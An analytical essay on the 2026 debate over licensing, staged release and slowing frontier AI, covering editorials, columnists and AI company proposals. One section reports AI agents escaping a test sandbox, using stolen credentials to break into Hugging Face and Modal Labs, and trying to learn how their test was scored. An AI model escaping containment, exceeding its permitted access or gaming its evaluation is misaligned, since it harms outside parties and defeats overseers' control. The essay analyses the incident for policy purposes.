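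Critics on the American left and right called the system licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress later described the framework as voluntary "in name only". A licensing statute would at least have specified which models it covered, which tests they had to pass, how long officials could take and where companies could appeal. In June a developer could learn these things only by releasing a model and waiting for a letter. Kahn's *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026) called American policy "still a mess" after the controls had ended.

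### The Economist: evaluate models, then release them in stages

Of the four boards, The Economist (2026) responded most fully, in its 4 July issue. Its leader, *America should not imprison frontier AI*, began by observing that new rules often follow disasters, as the creation of America's central bank followed the financial panic of 1907. AI had not yet caused a calamity, it said, "but it might", because Mythos and Sol, the GPT-5.6 model that OpenAI had restricted, were extraordinarily good at hacking and could become capable advisers to bioterrorists. The leader found it understandable that the administration wanted to act before a catastrophe.

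It thought the execution had been a mess, with officials making up rules as they went, bargaining with individual companies and putting Americans' access ahead of foreigners'. Still, the leader expected licensing to last now that it had begun, and discussed how it should work.

It gave two reasons against blocking powerful models permanently. The first was that a block would not work, because China's best models were only months behind and most were open-weight, so anyone could run them. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, already matched the best American models of the previous generation. A shortage of chips and an American crackdown on copying might delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, but only by months, "or a year at most". Banning Chinese models in America would not stop their makers, because they had a vast market at home.

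The second reason was that a block would do harm even if it worked. The abilities that make these models dangerous also make them useful, and societies adapt best when improvements come gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in capability when the models were released.

The Economist therefore welcomed the emerging practice, in which officials evaluate a model and its developer then releases it first to trusted institutions. It wanted to turn this into formal rules. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to tolerate and then "stand back", leaving the evaluation to technical experts in a government-supervised industry body.

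The argument about China shows that a block can only be temporary, but a short one could still be useful. If Chinese developers need a year to match Mythos, a staged release lets defenders use that year to repair the flaws it can find. The harder problem will come when somebody publishes an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, with no evaluation period or early access for trusted users. The leader contains no plan for that beyond a warning that a ban would fail. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser also concluded that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but they thought America could regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

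The argument about a sudden jump assumes that laboratories keep building models while regulators hold them back. It is a good objection to withholding finished models, but it does not apply in the same way to a development pause, which the leader does not discuss, because unreleased models would not accumulate during a real pause. A staged release also creates a smaller version of the problem, since the trusted institutions have a powerful tool that their competitors lack. The case for staged release therefore depends on keeping the stages short.

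### How an industry regulator works

The leader cited finance and electric power as industries with this structure. The best-known example in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Fees from the industry pay for most of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

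In electric power, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for keeping the grid running, with help from the utilities' engineers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back, or tell NERC to write one on a particular problem. A utility that breaks an approved standard can face heavy fines. NERC's standards were voluntary for decades, until Congress made them compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. This fits the pattern described at the start of the leader, in which rules come after a disaster.

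In an AI version, Congress might decide that no company may release a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen. The industry body would turn that decision into tests and a pass mark, which a government agency would approve. A laboratory would submit its model to the body's experts for testing. If the model passed, the laboratory would offer it to banks, hospitals and software companies for a few weeks, watch for trouble, and then open it to the public.

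The leader does not say who could refuse a release, and the example of FINRA and NERC offers little guidance. They mostly police firms' conduct and do not decide whether each product may go on sale. An AI regulator would need that additional power to make its evaluations binding.

FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates it. An AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important ones, and each would help write the tests that its closest rivals must pass. They could use the tests to keep out newcomers, which would be regulatory capture, or agree on tests that all of them find easy. Government approval of the rules is a check on both if the agency's experts understand the tests as well as the companies do, but the leader itself says that the private sector has more of that expertise.

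In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a hybrid public-private regulator modelled on the one that oversees brokers and stock markets. The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* called his proposal "similar to our own thoughts".

### What approving medicines suggests about approving models

Hassett, and Gary Marcus before him, had compared AI licensing to the approval of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined how far the comparison holds. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The firm runs the tests the regulator wants because it cannot sell the product without them, and the results allow the regulator to make an informed decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so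 they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. An AI laboratory that depends on its latest model for revenue would have the same incentive.

Carpenter and Ezell then list what the system needs in order to work.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The law treats each new molecule as a separate product | Extra training or added software can change what a model does |
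| Tests that measure the risk | Doctors know the likely harms, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to count them | Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, and a model may behave better in tests than in use |
| A regulator that can see the testing | Firms register their trials, and outside scientists help to design them | Developers disclose unevenly and may not record internal tests |
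| A way to catch evaders | Insurers and doctors avoid unapproved drugs | Big training runs need large data centres, which inspectors could watch, but developers can work in other countries |

The June episode concerned the first condition. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. If a jailbreak could turn Fable into Mythos, an official who had approved Fable as safe would have been wrong. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak could do that.

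Carpenter and Ezell consider the second condition perhaps the most important obstacle. Hacking meets it better than most AI risks do, because testers can count the flaws a model finds in real software. They have no comparable count for loss of control, or for help with a weapon that nobody has yet built. Financial regulators had a similar difficulty before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An industry body could bring more experts to the problem, but it could not buy a reliable test, because none exists.

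Staged release depends on someone following up on what the first users discover, and even the FDA struggles with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a survey of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs after approval. America employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing like that degree of oversight.

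A failed drug hurts nobody if it stays on the shelf, but someone may steal an unreleased model from a server, as the reports of intruders in Mythos suggest. This further difference from medicines affects the core of The Economist's plan, because an evaluation just before release can come too late for a model that thieves already have. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether governments should also require approval for large training runs, or for the data centres where companies train and store their models.

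Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. The FDA's predecessor began in 1906 with the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Approval before sale became a requirement in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works in 1962, as scientists developed better tests. That history supports The Economist's view that today's improvised evaluations are a reasonable place to start. But Carpenter and Ezell also say the worst AI risks may call for strict rules from the outset, because a catastrophe could be hard to recover from. Learning from mistakes is a sensible way to deal with hackers who steal money, but it would be a gamble when the risk is an engineered pandemic.

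### What The Economist changed since 2024

In August 2024 the paper had dismissed the premise of SB 1047 as a "quasi-religious belief". Two years later it accepted that AI might cause a calamity and supported evaluating models before general release, but the leader did not mention the earlier position.

The Economist's new recommendation is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it would have outsiders evaluate a model first, whereas the bill let the model's developer judge its safety. The Economist had also moved from supporting rules on what people do with AI to supporting rules on the models.

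The paper's fears remained narrower than those behind SB 1047. The leader is about people who misuse AI to hack or make weapons, and does not cover AI that escapes human control, which the bill also addressed. The paper still disliked holding technology back, as the leader's title shows.

The Economist changed its position partly because licensing had arrived without its help, and orderly licensing is better than disorderly licensing. But the models can also hack critical systems and might soon help bioterrorists, which would have been a reason for its leader to support evaluation even if the government had done nothing in June. If the models were harmless, the only sensible advice would have been to abolish the controls. Catastrophic risk therefore changed the recommendation, as it had not in 2024. The evidence had also changed. When The Economist opposed SB 1047, AI systems that could break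 into almost anything were a forecast. By July 2026, companies were using one to repair their software.

The paper had already said, in a leader of April 2023, that a dedicated regulator might follow later, and the plan for an industry body is a version of that.

### Martin Wolf wants a treaty with China

The FT's editorial board has not commented publicly on Mythos, the June order or the export controls. The paper's chief economics commentator, Martin Wolf, wrote in a June column that AI was definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt would probably fail. The Irish Times ran the column as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*.

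Wolf followed the historian Niall Ferguson, who described two arms races, one among a few American companies and the other between America and China. Washington had declined to restrain the companies largely because it feared losing to China, so controlling the race at home required an agreement with China. Wolf proposed that the two governments negotiate "some sort of AI disarmament treaty". His worries included cyberattacks, lethal pathogens and the loss of human accountability when machines make decisions.

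Wolf made more specific proposals in another Financial Times column that month, *We have to manage the AI revolution*. He argued that new AI software should go through something like the testing regime for medicines, that owners and managers should face criminal and civil penalties for the damage it causes, and that the rules should apply worldwide. Catastrophic risk was part of his case for approval before release, as he wrote that civilisation "might not survive" the shocks that AI threatened. He also quoted Anthropic's own statement that slowing the technology down, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing".

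Wolf and The Economist both saw that China was close behind, but they drew different conclusions. The Economist thought America could not restrict access to its models for long, while Wolf thought America could not regulate safely without China's agreement. Wolf's conclusion is more ambitious, but he did not explain the hardest part, which is what the two governments would give up and how each would check on the other. Checking would be harder than counting missiles because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

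In its mid-July article, The Economist agreed that rules common to America and China would be ideal but thought time was short. Hassabis had told the paper that the rest of the world would sign up to a system that America set up alone, and The Economist commented that he "may be right". That is more plausible for countries that depend on American models than for China, which has its own and would need some other reason to join.

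## Late July to December 2026: AI companies ask for a slowdown

Under the plan in The Economist's July leader, experts would evaluate finished models before developers released them in stages. Over the following months, the debate shifted to how fast companies should build new models. The laboratories had ignored the 2023 pause letter, but now their staff, and then their chief executives, were calling for slower development.

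### Anthropic's June post and the Hugging Face break-in

On 4 June, eight days before the Commerce Department forced its newest models off the market, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to stop, so that the world would "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as Chan and O’Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a ‘Pause’ in AI Development*. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of designing and training their successors. Its model Claude already wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

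Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and his colleague Marina Favaro suggested that the company might accept "a meaningful slowdown or pause" in its own work if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement, according to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should make the rules.

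Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only days earlier. Bloomberg's news report *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The agents found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models,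 and tried to get the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a second victim, Modal Labs.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its investigation in August. It concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and less to steal the answers.

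Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, so the break-in was a small, real case of lost control, the part of catastrophic risk that The Economist's July leader had left out. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, and the damage was minor. Sam Altman still called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training the model.

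### The petition

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

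The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later, with an outside body to confirm that every company was complying. The 2023 letter had already called for some of these tools, such as a way to track large pools of computing power, but the signatories wrote that the world still lacked them three years later.

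Meta's chief scientist signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". It is unclear whether this was a guest op-ed or an interview.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted a blunter objection to the laboratories' request from a former Microsoft executive, who said, "They could just stop."

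Axios gave the usual answer, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race, but if only one slows, it loses customers to the other, and the danger remains because the other is still building. Each then races whatever it expects its rival to do, and both get the outcome they like less. Promises don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. An inspector who can catch cheating would help, and the petition asked for roughly that.

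This answer gets weaker as the danger grows. A company that thinks its next model might kill everyone reduces the total risk by not building it, even if a rival carries on. The exception is a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals and that a worse one would otherwise take its place at the front. Anthropic has always justified its existence this way, so people who say "they could just stop" are disputing that belief.

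### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

In early September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who grasped the stakes, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said people building AI privately believed it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

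Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who was staying and Anthropic's alignment science lead, backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within ten years. A Breitbart newsletter reposted by HotAir quoted Hubinger and stressed that he meant models that companies might build in future, not those in use (Welborn, 2026, *AI Wizards Want to Govern the Muggles*).

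On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a general slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei knows the models well, but the essay includes no calculation to support this forecast.

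He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

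Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because competitors who agree to slow their products may be breaking competition law. Evaluators who work inside a company during training would also fill a gap in The Economist's July plan, which relied on evaluation just before release.

Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", though it is still a development pause in the broad sense. He now favoured pacing, which he had thought pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" of insight and wrote that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

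That explains why the research could wait, but not why the inspectors and treaties could. Amodei's second and third steps would have been easier in September 2026 if governments had started on them in 2023.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted their agreement the same day, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the whole sequence took nine hours. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI labs use to train their models, disagreed. At a conference three days later, he advised, "Run as fast as you can," as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

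### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any security incident. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

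Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI*.

| Measure | What Anthropic did by itself | What Amodei wants for the whole industry |
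|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Began working with them in the autumn | A legal duty for every frontier company |
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, by law |
| Slower training | Delayed one model by at least six weeks | Common limits on the pace of progress |

A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can improve on itself. If every model has to wait 14 days before it helps to build its successor, there can be at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait four. As long as each generation takes months to build, a 14-day wait makes little difference. It would matter if self-improvement sped up so much that a generation took only weeks, as Amodei fears. The waiting period has two gaps. Older models can keep doing research in the meantime, and for now Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier.

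Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI were large, and he believed companies could build it safely.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits are more ambitious than a waiting period. They are also harder to write into law, because regulators have no agreed way to measure how much more intelligent than people a model is.

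### Trump, and the next Congress

President Trump rejected the warnings at first. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also said a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president" was the only control the industry needed.

His administration's actions were less dismissive. By the end of November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though neither is a law that binds developers. Amodei said the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

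In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Such legislation will revive the argument over whether federal law should preempt state laws. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

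### The Journal doubts the messengers

The Wall Street Journal editorial board's view is known only second-hand. *Media Monitor* (2026), on the site Newsroom America, summarised a Journal opinion newsletter eight days after Amodei's first essay. According to the summary, the board said that rival chief executives' calls for a slowdown deserved scepticism because their warnings might be self-interested. The board reportedly added that there was reason for caution, but that regulatory overreaction had costs too.

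This is weak evidence because the summary contains no direct quotation about AI and mentions no particular measure. It also credits the whole newsletter to the editorial board, but other items in it describe signed articles, so the AI item may too.

If the summary is accurate, the board leaned against new rules, mainly because of the executives' motives and the cost of regulating. It acknowledged the danger, but nothing suggests that this changed its advice. Its position is what one would expect from a free-market paper. It is also consistent with the February editorial defending Anthropic against punishment by the Pentagon, since a board can object both to the government bullying a company and to that company asking for more government involvement.

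A worry about overreaction does not apply equally to everything on Amodei's list, though. Putting evaluators inside half a dozen very rich companies is a small intervention by the standards of banking or medicine, while a treaty limiting the pace of AI worldwide would be a large one. A sceptical editorial board could easily accept the evaluators and reject the treaty.

The Journal's owner has licensing deals with OpenAI and Meta, but the deals do not explain the scepticism, since the heads of those two companies took opposite sides.

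### The charge of self-interest, and the replies

Writers on both the right and the left took a similar view to the Journal's. John Carney and Alex Marlow, in their Breitbart newsletter, described a "cabal" persuading Washington to hold down potential competitors. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money so fast that finances, not safety, might explain the call for a slowdown.

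These accusations are hard to reconcile. Breitbart says the companies want to lock in a lead, while Wimbish and Dayen describe companies that can hardly afford to keep racing. The older charge of doom marketing is that a company frightens people to sell its next model, but such a company gains little by announcing that the model will be late. Each accusation could be true of a different company, or of one company at different times, but together they make a weaker case than they appear to.

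There is also evidence that does not depend on trusting the executives. Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems and reported them to the police before it knew they came from OpenAI. Coxon gave up his job to say that his employer was gambling with people's lives, which would be an odd way to promote its products. (He also thought Anthropic was the safest company to build the technology, a remark that Amodei was quick to repeat.)

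What Amodei proposed matters more than whether he was sincere. A company trying to shape the law to protect itself would probably ask for a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded anyone who complied from lawsuits. Amodei asked for the opposite on both points. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Companies would still have to pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

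Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the most careful version of the accusation. He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argued that the proposals all favoured Anthropic, which was already winning the race, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing law more aggressively instead.

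Karpf's best example is the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check the books of the energy company Enron. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

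Amodei's proposal answers the first part of this objection. He asked governments from the start to require evaluators at the other companies, and in November he included them in his outline for a law. The objection about pay would still apply under such a law unless the law also settled who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and how soon they may take a job at the company they have been watching.

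Mowshowitz, who supported Amodei on liability and state law, had a different complaint, which did not depend on Amodei having a selfish motive. Amodei's "race to the top" requires Anthropic to stay near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices. But staying near the front means building more powerful models, and rivals copy that too. Mowshowitz thought even Anthropic's standards were "woefully inadequate", so he did not think spreading them justified leading rivals to build more powerful models.

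### Thornhill and Wolf on slowing down

The Financial Times' columnists worried less about who was issuing the warnings. In a column that ran in The Straits Times in Singapore as *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill pointed out that companies admitted to releasing powerful models they did not fully understand and could not control. A succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said their old firms did not take safety seriously enough. Thornhill thought this was worth attention, and he attributed Trump's remark about a high-IQ president to "immense vanity".

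His main argument appeals to people who want AI to advance quickly. He says that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could lead to a furious public backlash and excessive regulation, which would hold the technology back more than sensible rules would now.

Thornhill and the Journal's board both feared overreaction but drew different conclusions. The board seems to have worried that a government would overreact to warnings, while Thornhill worried that it would overreact to an accident. Which is more likely depends on how probable the accident is, so a board that argues mainly from the cost of regulation still has to form a view on the risk.

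The precedent of nuclear power partly supports Thornhill. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But orders had collapsed before the accident as costs rose, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the backlash caused.

The argument is a good case for preventing an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but it hardly applies to the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger had in mind, because nobody would be left to take part in a backlash. The presumed FT editorial of May 2023 had used similar reasoning about discrimination and fraud, and Thornhill extended it to larger accidents.

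A second column, the Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), went further on 21 September, saying that slowing innovation was right, though practically and politically hard. It is apparently by Martin Wolf, whose FT columns the Irish paper reprints. The headline gives a reason missing from Thornhill's argument, which is that people have to decide before the evidence is complete because being proved correct will be worth nothing if the worst happens.

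If Wolf wrote the September column, he had added a call for slower innovation to his June calls for testing and a treaty. The practical difficulty remained, but by September the companies that would have to slow down were saying they wanted to, which removed one of the obstacles he had faced in June.

### Olson wants self-improvement research to stop

Two days after Amodei's first essay, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that it asked for far too little. Amodei had just told television interviewers that he agreed with Coxon. Olson wrote that if he did, he should halt research on AI that builds its own successors, which Coxon had warned about. Embedding outside auditors, she wrote, "simply kicks the can down the road".

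Researchers reply that they can do such work safely in a sandbox. Olson countered that the Hugging Face break-in had begun in a sandbox. She added that Anthropic and OpenAI had, for competitive reasons, hidden details of how their models process information, which made the models harder to monitor. Amodei conceded in his essay that researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models.

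She cited two precedents for giving something up. Biologists declared a moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium, to avoid spreading the means of making nuclear weapons.

The 1974 moratorium is a closer precedent for Olson's proposal than for the 2023 pause letter. The biologists stopped particular experiments while the rest of biology carried on, and Olson would stop one kind of AI research while companies went on selling their models. But that research is harder to define than gene splicing. Claude already wrote most of the code at Anthropic, so a ban on AI that helps to build AI would affect nearly everything the company did. A ban on research that runs without people would be less disruptive, but companies could move toward such research in small steps. Amodei's waiting period avoids the problem of definition by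 limiting when a new model may start helping, whatever kind of help it gives.

The Emirates are a weaker precedent because they gave up uranium enrichment in an agreement that brought them American nuclear technology. Anthropic would get nothing in return for stopping alone, and its rivals might gain.

Olson argued that stopping would not ruin Anthropic. She wrote that many businesses prefer small, cheap models for specific tasks, and that most of AI's remaining value lies in putting existing technology to work. In her view, Anthropic could be very valuable as a rather boring IT provider. She cited OpenAI's 80% price cut on its smaller Luna model in July as evidence of what customers want.

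The price cut also weakens her argument. If a small model can lose four-fifths of its price in one month, a company that sells only last year's technology may lose income quickly, and faster still if rivals keep improving their models. But Anthropic's shares later rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the training delay and the waiting period, according to Parekh, which is modest evidence on her side. Investors evidently did not mind six weeks, though their reaction is weak evidence of how they would take an indefinite halt.

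Of the three columns, Olson's gives catastrophic risk the most weight. She uses precedents and a business case to argue that the halt is possible, but the danger is the only reason she gives for wanting it.

### How far the columnists are from their boards

It is unclear what the editorial boards of the Financial Times, The Economist and Bloomberg thought of the slowdown, Trump's "hoax" remark or the chances of a law in the new Congress. By the autumn, the columnists had gone beyond the boards' earlier positions.

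The gap is widest at Bloomberg. In December 2025 the board worried that fifty state legislatures would hold back a booming industry, and in April 2026 it praised Anthropic for voluntarily limiting the release of Mythos. It could likewise welcome the 14-day wait. Olson thought such voluntary measures let the company continue the research it said was dangerous. The board's "single rule book" would also conflict with Amodei's plan, because a federal floor lets every state add its own rules.

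At the FT, the difference is more about urgency. The board last took a clear position in 2024, when it said that California should rework its bill and that federal rules would be better. Thornhill's call for stronger safeguards is compatible with that. The board had not argued for slowing innovation itself, and a 2023 piece presumed to be its editorial called pauses pointless without better governance. Amodei's plan might meet that condition, since it puts evaluators before limits on progress.

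The views of the Journal's contributors are harder to determine. Peggy Noonan wanted a pause of several years, but her column dates from 2023 and is poor evidence of what the paper's writers thought in 2026. Zuckerberg's argument was closer to the editorial board's.

In its July leader, The Economist raised an objection about a sudden jump in capability. That objection does not apply to Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would delay the next model instead of hiding a finished one. A reader who shares the paper's preference for gradual change could support the waiting period for that reason.

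## Do the arguments about China, cost and incumbents hold up?

Four arguments against restraint recur in the business press. The Journal's board based its February 2026 editorial on rivalry with China. Bloomberg's board worried about growth and the number of regulators. The Economist's business section accused technology giants of using red tape against smaller rivals. The Economist also warned in its July leader that withholding models would lead to a sudden jump in capability. In 2023 these arguments were mostly predictions, but by December 2026 there was evidence on each.

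### Restraint hands the lead to China

Supporters of the China argument expect economic and military power to depend heavily on AI. They argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, dangerous systems will still be built, but under an unaccountable government. Some advocates of a slowdown share this fear. Anthropic has warned that authoritarian regimes could set the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression.

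For the argument to succeed, three things have to be true:

1. The American lead is small enough for a delay to use up.
2. Chinese developers would keep advancing if American ones slowed.
3. No workable agreement could slow both.

Estimates of America's lead over China cluster around seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and data centres, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

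CAISI gets its figure by setting many models the same tasks. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then works out how long ago the best American model had the same ability as DeepSeek's model. On CAISI's published scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of success, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time.

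The estimated US lead depends heavily on the tasks tested. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included private ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. The Decoder, which suspected CAISI of a political agenda, disputed the trend more than the size of the lead. It pointed to independent measurements in which the gap was roughly constant, not widening as CAISI's chart suggested.

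The argument looked strongest in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 still trailed the best American models in hacking, the ability that had alarmed Washington. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models managed about 20 times. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap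 might grow to nine months.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

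Comparing the two countries' biggest sites slightly overstates the national difference. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts total US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about nine to one. The US advantage also depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that approves such sales while opposing safety rules because of China gives up more of its lead through the sales than it protects by opposing the rules.

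If America's lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep their present pace, a complete American halt would use up the lead in seven months, and halving the American pace would use it up in 14. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week training delay, they would use up about a fifth of the lead. The China argument is therefore strong against the pause of several years that Peggy Noonan wanted, if America paused alone, but much weaker against a delay of weeks.

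### The dispute over distillation

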